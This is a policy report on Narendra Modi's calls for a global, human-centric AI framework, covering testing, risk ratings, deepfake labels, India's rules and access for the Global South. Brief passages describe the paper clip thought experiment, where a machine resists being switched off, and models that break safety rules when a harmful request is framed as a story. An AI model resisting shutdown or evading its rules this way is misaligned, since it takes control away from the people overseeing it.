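# Narendra Modi's calls for a global framework on ethical, human-centric AI

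## What Modi has called for since 2023, and where

In August 2023, Narendra Modi, India's prime minister since 2014, began asking other governments for common rules on artificial intelligence (AI). He calls these rules a "global framework" and wants them to make AI "human-centric", which roughly means that AI should serve people and stay under their direction. He has repeated the request at the G20, the G7, BRICS and a series of international AI summits, often as a spokesman for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

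Modi has never published a draft of the framework, so his speeches are the only source for what it would contain. His office posts most of them in English on its website, PMIndia. The passages on AI are mostly short, and their content varies with the audience.

### The forums, and what a host can do in them

- The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and, since September 2023, the African Union. India held its yearly presidency in 2023.
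- The B20 is the G20's business arm. Companies and business organisations have used it since 2010 to send recommendations to the G20. The 2023 round, according to PMIndia (2023), produced 54 recommendations and 172 policy actions.
- The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a group of governments, formed in 2020, that supports work on responsible AI. India hosted its December 2023 summit and chaired it the following year.
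- The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.
- The G7 is a club of seven rich democracies. India does not belong to it, but the host country invites guests to "outreach" sessions, and Modi has attended as a guest.
- BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since admitted others, among them Iran, Egypt, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

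None of these bodies can pass laws. Their summits usually produce, at most, a leaders' declaration, which states political intentions but is not a treaty.

A host still has influence over what goes into that text. It sets the agenda, picks the guests, runs the drafting and can call extra meetings. India used most of these powers in 2023. Modi proposed an extra G20 summit by video for that November, as he noted in his opening remarks, published on PMIndia, and he used it to raise AI again. PIB, the Indian government's press office, describes the main G20 summit as the end of a year of meetings, in which working groups and outside groups such as the B20 submitted reports before the leaders adopted their declaration. A speech to the B20 in August could therefore, in principle, influence a G20 text in September. A host can also share its position, as President Emmanuel Macron of France did when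 he made Modi co-chair of the Paris AI summit. The Embassy of India, Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) records that Macron also asked him to give the opening address.

BRICS works by consensus, so the host cannot overrule other members, and any member can block a joint declaration. India got one at its 2026 summit only after negotiators had bridged a dispute between Iran and the United Arab Emirates over the conflict in West Asia, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026). The chair also changes every year, and the previous host's favoured projects tend to be dropped. Modi evidently sees this as a problem, since at the same summit he proposed a digital register of BRICS decisions that would show who is responsible for each one, its deadline and its progress.

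Modi has less influence over a summit's texts when he attends as a guest. At the 2026 G7 summit in Evian, France, he spoke at a working lunch on AI that also included the chief executives of leading AI companies, according to News On AIR (2026), the news service of India's state radio. The lunch gave him an influential audience, but the G7's members write the group's texts.

### The B20 speech of 27 August 2023

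PMIndia gives the speech in full. Modi spent most of it talking to the executives about subjects other than AI, including India's moon landing four days earlier, supply chains, millet, "green credits" and an international day for consumer care. He raised AI near the end, straight after cryptocurrency, among problems that nobody could have imagined 10 or 15 years before.

Modi said that "a global framework needs to be established" for cryptocurrency, taking account of everyone with a stake, and that AI needed a similar approach. He said the excitement about AI came with ethical questions about the training and retraining of workers, algorithmic bias (software treating some groups worse than others, often because of the data behind it) and the effect on society. He also expected disruption in one sector after another, growing deeper each time, and said this challenge too "requires a solution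 under a global framework".

Modi wanted companies and governments to solve these problems together, to ensure "the expansion of Ethical AI". The word "expansion" shows that he was asking for more AI of an approved kind, from the people who would sell it. He asked the B20 only to discuss and think about these topics.

Modi presumably paired AI with cryptocurrency because both cross borders easily, but he did not explain his reasoning. He cited aviation and finance as precedents, industries for which the world had built frameworks while they were growing. Civil aviation has a treaty and a United Nations agency that sets standards under it. In banking, a committee of central banks and supervisors writes the Basel standards, and each country then puts them into its own law. Modi did not say which of these arrangements he had in mind for AI.

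Modi used the phrase "global framework" twice in the speech, once for cryptocurrencies and once for AI, and he did not propose a single set of rules to cover both. News reports quickly blurred this. The Free Press Journal's *B20 Summit India 2023* (2023), an agency story, applied "global framework" to cryptocurrencies in its headline and only "ethical use" to AI. News On AIR's *PM calls for ethical use of Artifical Intelligence* made the same split in its headline, although its first sentence reported a call for a global framework on AI. The Federal's *PM Modi calls for ethical use of AI* (2023) was the closest to what he said, leading with the AI framework and treating cryptocurrency as a separate matter.

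Two weeks later, at the G20 summit, Modi asked for global standards on cryptocurrency modeled on the Basel standards. He made his AI proposal separately, without mentioning Basel.

### The G20 proposal and the later calls

On 19 August 2023, eight days before the B20 speech, Modi had already told the G20's digital ministers in Bengaluru that they could "develop a framework for safe and responsible use" of AI. The remark takes up one sentence of PMIndia's *PM's video message during G20 Digital Economy Ministerial Meet*, in a list that also includes digital health and tools for farmers.

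The better-known wording seems to date from the G20 leaders' summit in New Delhi on 10 September. Modi thought it was time to go beyond the AI principles the G20 had adopted in 2019, and he asked the group to set up "a framework for Responsible Human-Centric AI governance". He added that his government would contribute suggestions and try to ensure that all countries benefited from AI in development, work and research (PMIndia, *PM's Statement at G20 Summit Session 3*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more concrete about the type of institution she wanted. She suggested an oversight body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to Bloomberg's *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023).

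Modi used stronger language over the next three months. At the video summit on 22 November, he said countries should work together on "global regulation" of AI and warned about deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings of things that never happened. In December, he extended the framework to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The table lists the main calls from 2023 to 2026 that each added something new.

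| Date | Forum | India's role | New element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2023 | G20 digital ministers, Bengaluru | Host | A framework for safe and responsible use |
| 27 August 2023 | B20, New Delhi | Host | Business as a partner; aviation and finance as precedents |
| 10 September 2023 | G20 summit, New Delhi | Host | "Responsible Human-Centric AI governance" |
| 22 November 2023 | G20 virtual summit | Host | "Global regulation"; the danger of deepfakes |
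| 12 December 2023 | GPAI, New Delhi | Host | A time limit; protocols for frontier AI |
| 11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Co-chair | Governance as a way to spread AI as well as to limit risk |
| July 2025 | BRICS, Rio de Janeiro | Member | Global standards for verifying digital content |
| 23 November 2025 | G20 summit, Johannesburg | Member | A "global compact" with outright prohibitions |
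| 19 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Host | The five MANAV principles |
| 17 June 2026 | G7, Evian | Guest | Access to frontier models for democracies |
| 12 September 2026 | BRICS, New Delhi | Host | Training for negotiators from the Global South |

India hosted seven of the eleven events, partly through a coincidence of scheduling, so Modi could put this request on the agenda himself at most of them.

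Modi's term for the framework he wants keeps changing. In his Paris address on PMIndia, he preferred "governance and standards" to "regulation", which suggests law. He said that governance "is not just about managing risks and rivalries" but also about innovation and access for poorer countries. In Rio, he asked for standards that would show where digital content came from. In PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*, he also welcomed a separate BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance as "a positive step".

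The Johannesburg version has the most content for its length. In PMIndia's *PM's statement during the G20 Summit Session 3*, Modi asked for a compact built on human oversight, safety by design and transparency, plus strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Systems that affect life, security or public trust would have to be auditable. A diplomat could start drafting from that list, which would be hard to do from the B20 speech.

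Modi's two main calls of mid-2026 had somewhat different aims. At Evian, according to the text PMIndia published, he argued that "democratic nations" should have access to frontier models to defend their critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Three months later, with the leaders of Russia, China and Iran among his guests, he asked for equal participation in defining the rules for AI, cyberspace, outer space and biotechnology. According to IANS's *Must strive to transform Global South from 'rule-taker to rule-shaper'* (2026), he said the Global South had to turn from a "rule-taker" into a "rule-shaper", and that BRICS could help by giving its young diplomats legal expertise and practice in negotiation. The two calls don't contradict each other, because access to models is separate from a say over rules, but several BRICS governments would be hard to persuade to accept a framework that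 reserved the best models for democracies.

Modi spoke about AI again on 20 November 2026, at a cultural forum of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China and Russia. He suggested that members use AI to translate ancient literature faster, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *PM Modi pitches cultural diplomacy as key to global peace* (2026).

Modi's ministers have also called for AI governance. In July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva that the United Nations was the appropriate place to build a consensus on AI, according to ANI's *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026). Modi himself has mostly not said in his speeches who should write the rules. On 3 December the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, instead emphasized national capabilities and trusted partnerships, according to Hindustan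 Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026).

### What "human-centric" means

Modi used "human-centric" for economics before he settled on it for AI. At the G20 summit in September 2023, he contrasted a "Human Centric Vision" with a "GDP Centric Approach". He contrasted human-centric with "finance-centric" in Johannesburg and with "machine-centric" in New Delhi in 2026. The first two contrasts are about who benefits, and only the last is about people and machines.

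Modi set out his position most fully in the MANAV vision, which he presented at the AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. *Manav* means "human" in Hindi, and each letter stands for a principle. The wording below comes from the speech on PMIndia. The last column is an interpretation, since Modi did not sort the principles himself.

| Principle | Modi's wording | Duty or value? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and ethical systems | AI "must be built on ethical guidelines" | A value, until somebody writes the guidelines |
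| Accountable governance | "Transparent rules and robust oversight" | A duty, apparently for governments |
| National sovereignty | "Data belongs to those who generate it" | A right, and so a duty for whoever collects the data |
| Accessible and inclusive | AI "must not be a monopoly, but a multiplier" | A value; nobody in particular has to act |
| Valid and legitimate | AI "must be lawful and verifiable" | A duty for those who build and use AI systems |

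The clearest duty is the one under "valid and legitimate", that AI be "lawful" and "verifiable", because an inspector can determine whether a company has obeyed the law and whether its system can be checked. The "lawful" requirement adds nothing in a country that has no law on AI. The "verifiable" requirement goes further, because a developer could comply with every existing statute and still sell a system that outsiders cannot examine.

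The phrase "accountable governance" does not specify what must be done or who must be accountable to whom. Modi gave part of the answer later the same day, when he told the other leaders that AI companies should replace the "black box" with a "glass box" so that outsiders can see and check their safety rules. PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also records him reminding the companies of their responsibility to pursue purpose as well as profit.

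The sovereignty principle leaves unclear who owns data, and better drafting alone will not fix that. In the speech, data belongs to "those who generate it", which sounds like a farmer, a patient or a firm. A few days later, in *Shaping a Human-Centric Future for AI*, an article under his own name, Modi (2026) gave the same principle as "Respect for national rights over data", which makes the owner look like the state. The principle's title, "National Sovereignty", fits the article's wording better. Suppose an Indian hospital patient is happy to share her scans with a foreign developer but the government is not. She might well prevail under the speech's wording, but the government would prevail under the article's.

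The five parts of the MANAV acronym do not explicitly include the idea that a person should make the final decision, which most people would expect under "human-centric". "Robust oversight" may have been meant to cover it. Modi does hold this view. In Johannesburg he said that ultimate responsibility for decisions must always remain with human beings, and in the MANAV speech he compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route while the driver chooses the direction.

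### The deadline and the change of tone

Modi sounded most alarmed at the GPAI summit on 12 December 2023, six weeks after Bletchley Park. He said AI could be the century's most significant tool of development but "can also play the greatest role in destroying the 21st century". He talked about deepfakes, data theft and terrorists getting AI-equipped weapons. He said the world "should not waste even one moment" and that "we have to complete the global framework within a given time limit".

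In the text on PMIndia, Modi notes that only a few days of the year remain, but he does not specify the time limit. He did not repeat the demand in Paris, Johannesburg or Evian, or when he presented MANAV. At the 2026 BRICS summit he again set something like a deadline, asking for ten proposals for reforming global governance to be ready by the next summit. That roadmap also covers the UN Security Council and the international financial institutions, with AI as one item under "rule-making".

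By February 2026 Modi's tone had changed. He said some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and declared, "India does not see fear in AI. India sees fortune in AI." The change was probably due in large part to the setting, since he was hosting a summit and courting investors, and had little reason to dwell on destruction. Three Indian companies had launched AI models at the summit, and Modi ended by inviting the world to design and develop in India.

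Modi was still worried about AI. In the same speech, he likened it to nuclear power, which can destroy as well as build, and warned that deepfakes were destabilising open societies. In the leaders' session that day, he raised the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up all the world's resources. That fear was stranger and larger than any in the B20 speech, but he no longer spoke with urgency.

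Modi has raised common international rules, deepfakes, a share for the Global South and the retraining of workers through most of the period. At Evian, nearly three years after the B20, he again cited aviation as a model, this time with shipping instead of finance. He has raised algorithmic bias less consistently. It was among his first worries in 2023, and he opened the Paris summit with an example. An AI app asked to draw someone writing with the left hand, he said, will most likely draw a right-hander, because right-handers dominate its training data. The word "bias" does not occur in his Johannesburg statement, the speech that introduced MANAV or his remarks at Evian.

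## The rules he proposed: testing, risk ratings and labels for AI-made content

Modi gave his most detailed list of rules at the GPAI summit in December 2023, where he called for the global framework to be finished within a time limit. According to the text on PMIndia, he said the framework would include "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools". He also put two ideas to experts as questions, a software watermark and a colour-coded audit. Since then he has also called for bans, authenticity labels and child safety, and demanded that companies show their safety rules.

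### Testing before release

Modi has not settled who does the testing, what counts as a pass or what happens after a failure. Nobody can apply a testing protocol without knowing these things.

The phrase "high-risk or frontier" also covers two different kinds of system. A program that sorts loan applications is high-risk because a mistake can make a family lose its house, but it may be old and simple. A frontier model is powerful whatever people use it for. One protocol could hardly test both, because a tester would check the loan program for unfair refusals and the frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a power company's computers.

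Modi seems to have known that he had not specified what a tool must do to pass the tests. Later in the same speech, he asked how much testing a tool should go through before it reaches the market, and which data sets would be suitable.

In Johannesburg in November 2025, Modi put more emphasis on audits. According to the statement on PMIndia, the "global compact" he proposed there would make AI systems auditable if they affect "human life, security, or public trust". An audit can cover what a system did after release as well as how it behaved in trials, so the company has to keep records and let an outsider read them. Modi did not say who the outsider would be. "Public trust" is a very broad category that a strict auditor could apply to a newspaper's chatbot.

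Using AI for crime or terrorism is already illegal, so the compact's bans on it would change little unless they also put duties on developers, such as building models that refuse to help.

At the G7 in Evian in June 2026, Modi asked for "common standards, testing frameworks, and regulatory sandboxes", according to the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026). In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product on a limited number of users while a regulator watches and relaxes some of the usual rules. The official summary on PMIndia has "regulatory guidelines" instead, but this is probably loose wording, since Modi's own post on the same page also has "sandboxes".

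The rules for civil aviation and shipping, the models he cited at Evian, address the questions he left open. A national regulator supervises an aircraft maker's tests of a new design and checks the results against a published airworthiness code. A design that fails is not certified and cannot carry passengers. Other countries generally accept the certificate because they have agreed to the same minimum standards. In shipping, officials at a port can inspect a foreign ship and detain it if it is unsafe.

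This is much harder to do for AI. Suppose a new American model breaks into four of ten practice networks. An Indian tester might fail it, while an American tester passes it because the company monitors its users. In aviation, they could settle the disagreement by consulting the code, which regulators wrote using lessons from decades of crashes. AI has no such code, and testers have to keep replacing their tests as models become too capable for them. A company can also change its model every few weeks, while an aircraft maker needs approval for any major change to a certified design.

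In October 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, came closer to saying who would be in charge. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that he urged the countries with the world's top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. A group that small could agree on a pass mark fairly quickly, but it would leave out nearly all of the Global South. Modi had asked BRICS only a month earlier for equal participation in making the rules.

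### Red, yellow and green

At the GPAI summit, Modi asked experts in India's central and state governments whether they could set up an audit that would sort AI tools into red, yellow or green "based on their capabilities". In the same passage, he asked about training AI on government data and about a standard AI curriculum. The risk rating was not part of the global framework. He did not ask other countries to adopt the colours, and they do not appear in his Johannesburg, MANAV or Evian speeches.

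India's pollution control boards already use a similar system for industries, grading them by colour according to how much they pollute. A "red" factory faces stricter conditions than a "green" one. Modi did not mention this precedent or say what a red rating would mean for an AI tool. It could mean a ban, a licence requirement or only a warning to buyers.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly rates AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for others, such as hiring and credit decisions. The two approaches can give opposite results for the same product:

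| System | Rating by capability | Rating by use |
|---|---|---|
| A simple program that ranks job applicants | Green, because it can do very little | High-risk, because it affects people's livelihoods |
| A frontier model that suggests recipes | Red, because it could also write attack software | Low-risk, because a bad recipe does little harm |

Rating by capability works better for dangers that come from the model itself, because someone who steals a model meant for recipes can use it for something else. Unfair treatment often comes from quite crude software, so rating by use works better there. European lawmakers combined the two approaches. They added separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and they presume a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

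Capability ratings are also hard to keep current. A model that only writes text can do far more after a company connects it to a web browser and lets it run programs, so an auditor might have to rate it again within a couple of months. A model that deserved a red rating in 2023 would also look modest by today's standards.

### The garba video

Modi's interest in labels began with deepfakes. In November 2023, as deepfakes of Bollywood actresses spread online, Modi told journalists that he was a victim too. He pointed to a video that seemed to show him dancing the garba, a Gujarati folk dance, with a group of women. He said he had not danced it since he left school (Naik, 2023, *PM doppelganger says it's him in garba clip*).

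The video showed Vikas Mahante, a professional Modi lookalike, and was not a deepfake. Days before Modi's remark, the fact-checking site BOOM had traced it to a Diwali party at a leisure centre in Harrow, London. In *Video of Narendra Modi Lookalike Viral As PM Doing Garba*, BOOM's Hazel Gandhi (2023) matched the background and the guests' clothes with footage Mahante had posted himself. Mahante confirmed that he was the dancer. Alt News, another Indian fact-checking site, also identified him.

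Modi was right that deepfakes were a problem, but his example was a genuine recording with a false caption. Even if every AI tool watermarked its output, that would not have caught it. His sincere mistake also points to a different danger, that a dishonest politician can dismiss a real and embarrassing video as a deepfake.

Around the same time, Modi suggested to OpenAI's leaders that they put an "AI-generated" label on what people make with their tools, according to Business Today's *PM Modi expresses concern over deepfakes at G20 Summit* (2023). At the G20's virtual summit on 22 November, he asked for "global regulation" but gave no details. The Embassy of India, Cairo's *English translation of Prime Minister’s Opening remarks* (2023) is marked as an approximate translation from Hindi, so the use of "regulation" rather than "framework" may not mean much.

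### How labels work, and how people get round them

At the GPAI summit three weeks later, Modi asked about a software watermark. In February 2026 he compared authenticity labels to the nutrition labels on food, and at Evian he recommended watermarks and "content authentication tools". Watermarks, labels and content authentication are three different techniques.

An AI tool can put a watermark in the content itself by making changes to the pixels or sound that are too small for a person to notice. A detector designed for that pattern can find them. Watermarks usually survive ordinary copying and compression, but a determined attacker can often remove them. *UnMarker* (Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that disrupts the frequency patterns robust image watermarks must use. The attack needed no access to the detector and cut the detection rate to 43% even for the most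 resistant type. A forger can also add a watermark to a real photograph so that people take it for a fake.

A camera or an AI tool can attach a signed origin record to a file, stating what made the file and when. The cryptographic signature makes later tampering detectable. But anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and many websites remove it when they process an upload. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post tested eight platforms with a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried such a record. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice that the video was not real.

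A visible label, such as a caption or a logo in the corner, needs no detector, but anyone can crop it out or cover it up. All three techniques also work only if the tool's maker takes part. A forger can choose a tool without a watermark, or run a downloaded model with the watermark switched off.

The nutrition label is a poor comparison because a food company can be identified, and an inspector can buy its products and test them. People who make harmful deepfakes tend to be anonymous and have a strong reason to leave the label off.

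Even a fairly successful labelling scheme can mislead people. If a hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 clips, of which 50,000 are synthetic, and 80% of the synthetic clips are labelled, 10,000 fakes remain unlabelled. They make up about 1% of the 960,000 unlabelled clips, compared with the 5% of all clips that were fake before labelling.

A viewer who now trusts unlabelled clips more is right on average. But the remaining 10,000 include the clips whose makers worked to avoid a label, and those are likely to be the most harmful. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). When they put warnings on some false headlines, readers were more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning.

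Labeling real clips as AI-made is a problem too. If the same platform's detector does this to only 1% of the 950,000 real clips, it mislabels 9,500 of them, and nearly one in five of its "AI" labels is wrong.

Modi may have wanted something stronger, since he said in the MANAV speech on PMIndia that labels should let people know "what is real and what is AI-generated". A label for real content would need signed records from cameras and phones, and viewers would then treat anything without a record as unknown. In theory, that would fix the problem of misplaced trust, but it would also cast doubt on genuine footage from people with old phones and on witnesses who remove the record to protect themselves.

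### Child safety

Modi's proposals for children are less developed than those for labels. In February 2026 he said that AI should be "child-safe and family-guided", just as a school carefully chooses its syllabus. At Evian he said that AI could teach children in their own languages but also expose them to misinformation, deepfakes and exploitation. He said the outcome depends on values, design choices and governance. He did not propose a minimum age, a banned feature or a duty on companies.

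The syllabus comparison is hard to apply in practice because a chatbot writes each answer on the spot. A school can read a textbook before buying it, but nobody can read every chatbot answer in advance. A regulator would have to test how a model treats a child in many sample conversations. The company would also need a way to tell which users are children, which raises privacy questions. "Family-guided" AI would also leave a good deal to parents, many of whom know less about AI than their children do.

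### The glass box and the paper clips

Modi made three suggestions about ethical AI to the leaders at the February 2026 summit, according to PMIndia's summary. They were the "glass box", a trusted global framework for training data, and clear human values to guide AI. He wanted the data framework because a model that learns from unreliable data will give unreliable answers.

The glass box could mean published rules or an understandable model, and these are very different demands. Companies can easily publish rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released long documents about how they want their models to behave. But a model consists of billions of numbers set during training, and even its developers can explain only some of what those numbers do. A company could publish a rule against helping with weapons and still sell a model that breaks it when a user phrases the request as a story.

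Modi spoke of safety rules, so he was probably asking for the easier thing. But he also wanted the rules to be "verifiable", which is harder because checking that a model follows a rule requires access to the model and a lot of testing. The glass box therefore depends on the testing protocols from 2023 and has the same gaps.

He illustrated the point about values with the paper clip problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In the story, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips turns factories, then farmland, then everything else into paper clips. It has no ill will, but its goal gives no weight to anything else. It also resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it could then make no more paper clips.

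Modi's conclusion that humans must always determine the direction is sensible, but it isn't quite the lesson of the paper clip story, in which humans did choose the machine's goal. The trouble came from a goal that left out nearly everything people care about, and from a machine too capable to correct. A glass box would not have helped much either, since the rule "make as many paper clips as possible" was already transparent.

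### What India has done at home

India has gone furthest on labels. The IT ministry published draft rules in October 2025 and issued the final version on 10 February 2026, according to *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a note from the Indian data-security industry body DSCI. The rules took effect on 20 February, the day after Modi's nutrition-label speech, so he was asking the world to adopt a requirement his government had just issued.

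The rules apply to audio, images and video that AI has made or altered to look real. They do not cover text, although Modi mentioned it in his speech. Services that offer AI creation tools must label the results prominently. Large social media platforms must ask users before publication whether a post is AI-generated and check the answer with technical tools, according to BestMediaInfo. Where possible, the content must also carry permanent metadata or an identifier. Singh (2026) reports in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that routine editing, accessibility improvements and some educational uses are exempt, and that the ministry dropped a plan to make labels fill 10% of the picture.

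A platform that breaks the rules can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection that keeps it from being liable for its users' posts. The ministry also shortened the deadlines for removing content and answering complaints:

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A government or court order to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
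| A general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit covers all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it (Outlook Business, *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content*, 2026). Singh reports that free-speech advocates worry platforms will rely on automatic filters and remove satire and political comment along with the fakes. Their worry seems justified, because a moderator who has three hours to act and whose company could lose its legal protection will usually delete a post before checking it carefully.

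The rules also clear up a confusion in Modi's speeches. In Johannesburg he wanted to prohibit using AI for deepfakes, but elsewhere he wanted labels on AI-made content, which make sense only if the content is allowed to stay up. The rules require Indian platforms to label lawful synthetic media and remove unlawful synthetic media. The garba video would still not need an AI label under either rule.

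The ministry has since taken smaller steps to extend its oversight. In August 2026 it was considering a rule that would make platforms follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). In November the government issued an advisory asking streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

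India has done much less about testing. In March 2024 the IT ministry told platforms to get its permission before they offered under-tested AI models to Indian users, then dropped the demand two weeks later. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 contain recommendations in six areas and seven principles. The following month the government told the upper house of parliament that existing laws and sector regulators could handle AI and a single AI law was unnecessary at that stage.

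Modi has called for global rules since 2023, but India still has no AI law, which has left him open to a charge of inconsistency. GZERO Media's *Dreams of a dancing Modi* is more critical, accusing the government of promoting AI while cracking down on uses that offend it. It notes that officials considered asking Meta to break WhatsApp's encryption to find the makers of deepfakes of politicians.

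The government replies that it used the laws it had. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said in July 2026 that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, and that "we may need to make a new law" for the next ones. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, quotes him as saying that the time for regulation "is getting right". This is a fair answer for deepfakes, because the labelling rules are binding and stricter than anything Modi has asked of other countries. It is a weak answer for frontier models, because his government spent more than two years after his urgent appeal at the GPAI summit without a lasting rule on testing them.

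Vaishnaw announced on 8 October that a consultation paper on AI regulation would appear within a month. It would focus on safety and deepfakes, and industry would be primarily responsible for dealing with the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks now justified a law. By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

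## Open technology and a share for the Global South

Modi also wants the global framework to spread AI to countries that cannot build it themselves. He made this case most fully on 11 February 2025, in his opening address to the Paris summit. In 2026 he also called for shared code, access to frontier models and a say in writing the rules.

### The Paris address

Modi said in Paris that governments had to set standards together because AI was spreading so fast between countries that depend heavily on each other. According to the text on PMIndia, he said that governance included promoting innovation and ensuring access for all, and that computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest in the Global South.

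Modi uses the word "governance" broadly, to include access to AI. He said that "we must pool together resources and talent", develop open-source systems, build good datasets "free from biases" and root the technology in local ecosystems. Most of this is work for funders and engineers rather than regulators, who can require a company to test a model but cannot make anyone build a data centre in Malawi. Modi did not say who would pay for access.

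Modi made a modest offer to other countries, promising to share India's experience and expertise. India already had a public-private scheme for pooling computing power, he said, but it served "our start-ups and researchers".

Unbiased datasets are harder to build than Modi implied, as his own example of the left-handed writer shows. Only about one person in ten is left-handed, so a collection of photographs that accurately reflected the population would still show mostly right-handers, and a model trained on it could still draw the wrong hand. To fix this, a developer has to overrepresent left-handers, which means choosing what the model should do well. Somebody would have to make a similar choice for each of India's languages.

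Modi argued that technology changes work without abolishing it, though people would need retraining. He asked for green power and smaller AI models, pointing out that the human brain can compose poetry using less power than most light bulbs. He presented smaller models as a matter of sustainability, but they matter at least as much for access because they can run on cheap computers.

### A payment network and a frontier model

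Modi cites India's digital public infrastructure, the shared national systems for identity, payments and data that companies can build on, as evidence that a developing country can do this. He said in Paris that India had built it for over 1.4 billion people "at a very low cost" and that it was the foundation of the country's AI mission. A year later he told the leaders in New Delhi that India was sharing it with the world and that AI should move in the same direction.

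The best-known part is UPI, the payment network. A shopper scans a code with any of several apps, and the app sends a request to a central switch run by a bank-owned non-profit company. The switch then sends instructions to the shopper's bank to take out the money and to the shopkeeper's bank to add it. Private companies compete to provide the apps, while public authorities and the banks control the rules.

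Each use of a frontier model costs more than a UPI payment, which is a short message that costs almost nothing to process. When India abolished merchant fees on ordinary UPI payments in 2020, the banks and the government could bear the expense. Every answer from a large model takes time on an expensive chip, on top of what the developer has already spent on training. No government could easily make a frontier model free for everyone who now uses UPI.

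India also has more control over UPI, its digital payment system, than over American AI models. Mishra (2026), in *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, objects that Google and Walmart lead the UPI market and that big technology companies also dominate the cloud systems underneath. This is a fair criticism of the word "public", but it understates India's control. Google has to follow India's payment rules to serve Indian customers, while India has no comparable power over a model that an American company trains in the United States under American law.

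Upkeep may be the largest difference between UPI and a frontier model. UPI has needed constant maintenance since 2016, but its basic task of making payments has not changed. A frontier model falls behind within months, so a country that receives one will soon need its successor.

Modi's comparison works better for what surrounds a model, such as datasets, shared computers and applications. Mishra describes one such application, Bharat-VISTAAR, a multilingual AI tool that advises farmers by combining their identity records with crop information. In principle, its operators could replace the underlying model and keep the rest. The Tribune's *India’s AI ambition faces structural limits* similarly finds that India is strong in applications and starting to build models, but limited by a lack of computing power.

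### India's computers and datasets

Modi gave figures for the AI mission at the February 2026 leaders' session, which PMIndia summarises. The later rows come from a reply to parliament, reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), and from Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). GPUs are the chips used to train and run most AI models, and AIKosh is the government's platform for sharing datasets and models.

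| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs available | 38,000 | February 2026 |
| GPUs promised within six months | 24,000 more | February 2026 |
| Datasets on AIKosh | Over 7,500 | February 2026 |
| AI models on AIKosh | 270 | February 2026 |
| Projects approved for subsidised computing | 237 | August 2026 |
| GPU hours approved for them | 9.3 million | August 2026 |
| GPUs in the latest bidding round | 10,000 | October 2026 |

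Even the full 62,000 GPUs would be a small number by frontier standards. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 at one site in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2025, and the largest clusters have grown since. India's GPUs also belong to more than a dozen companies, so a developer could not easily use them all for one training run. More than two-thirds of the 18,693 GPUs in the first bidding round were Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip.

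The more surprising problem is that Indians are underusing the GPUs they have. If all 38,000 ran around the clock, they would supply 9.3 million hours in about ten days. That figure may exclude the hours for foundation models (large, general-purpose models), which the reply lists separately. But a senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

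In response, the government plans to support the suppliers by buying five years of time on the 10,000 new GPUs and allocating it to applicants as they apply. At the average price from the first three rounds, about ₹115 an hour, that would cost about ₹50 billion, nearly half the mission's budget of ₹104 billion.

Officials also expect to encourage the companies to sell capacity worldwide, but at commercial rates, because the government subsidises the lower Indian price. A start-up in Nairobi would therefore pay more than one in Bengaluru to use the same chip, even when chips are idle. India could offer some of that idle time to other developing countries at the Indian price, which would be an inexpensive way to act on Modi's remarks in Paris about pooling resources.

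### The common good and India's own models

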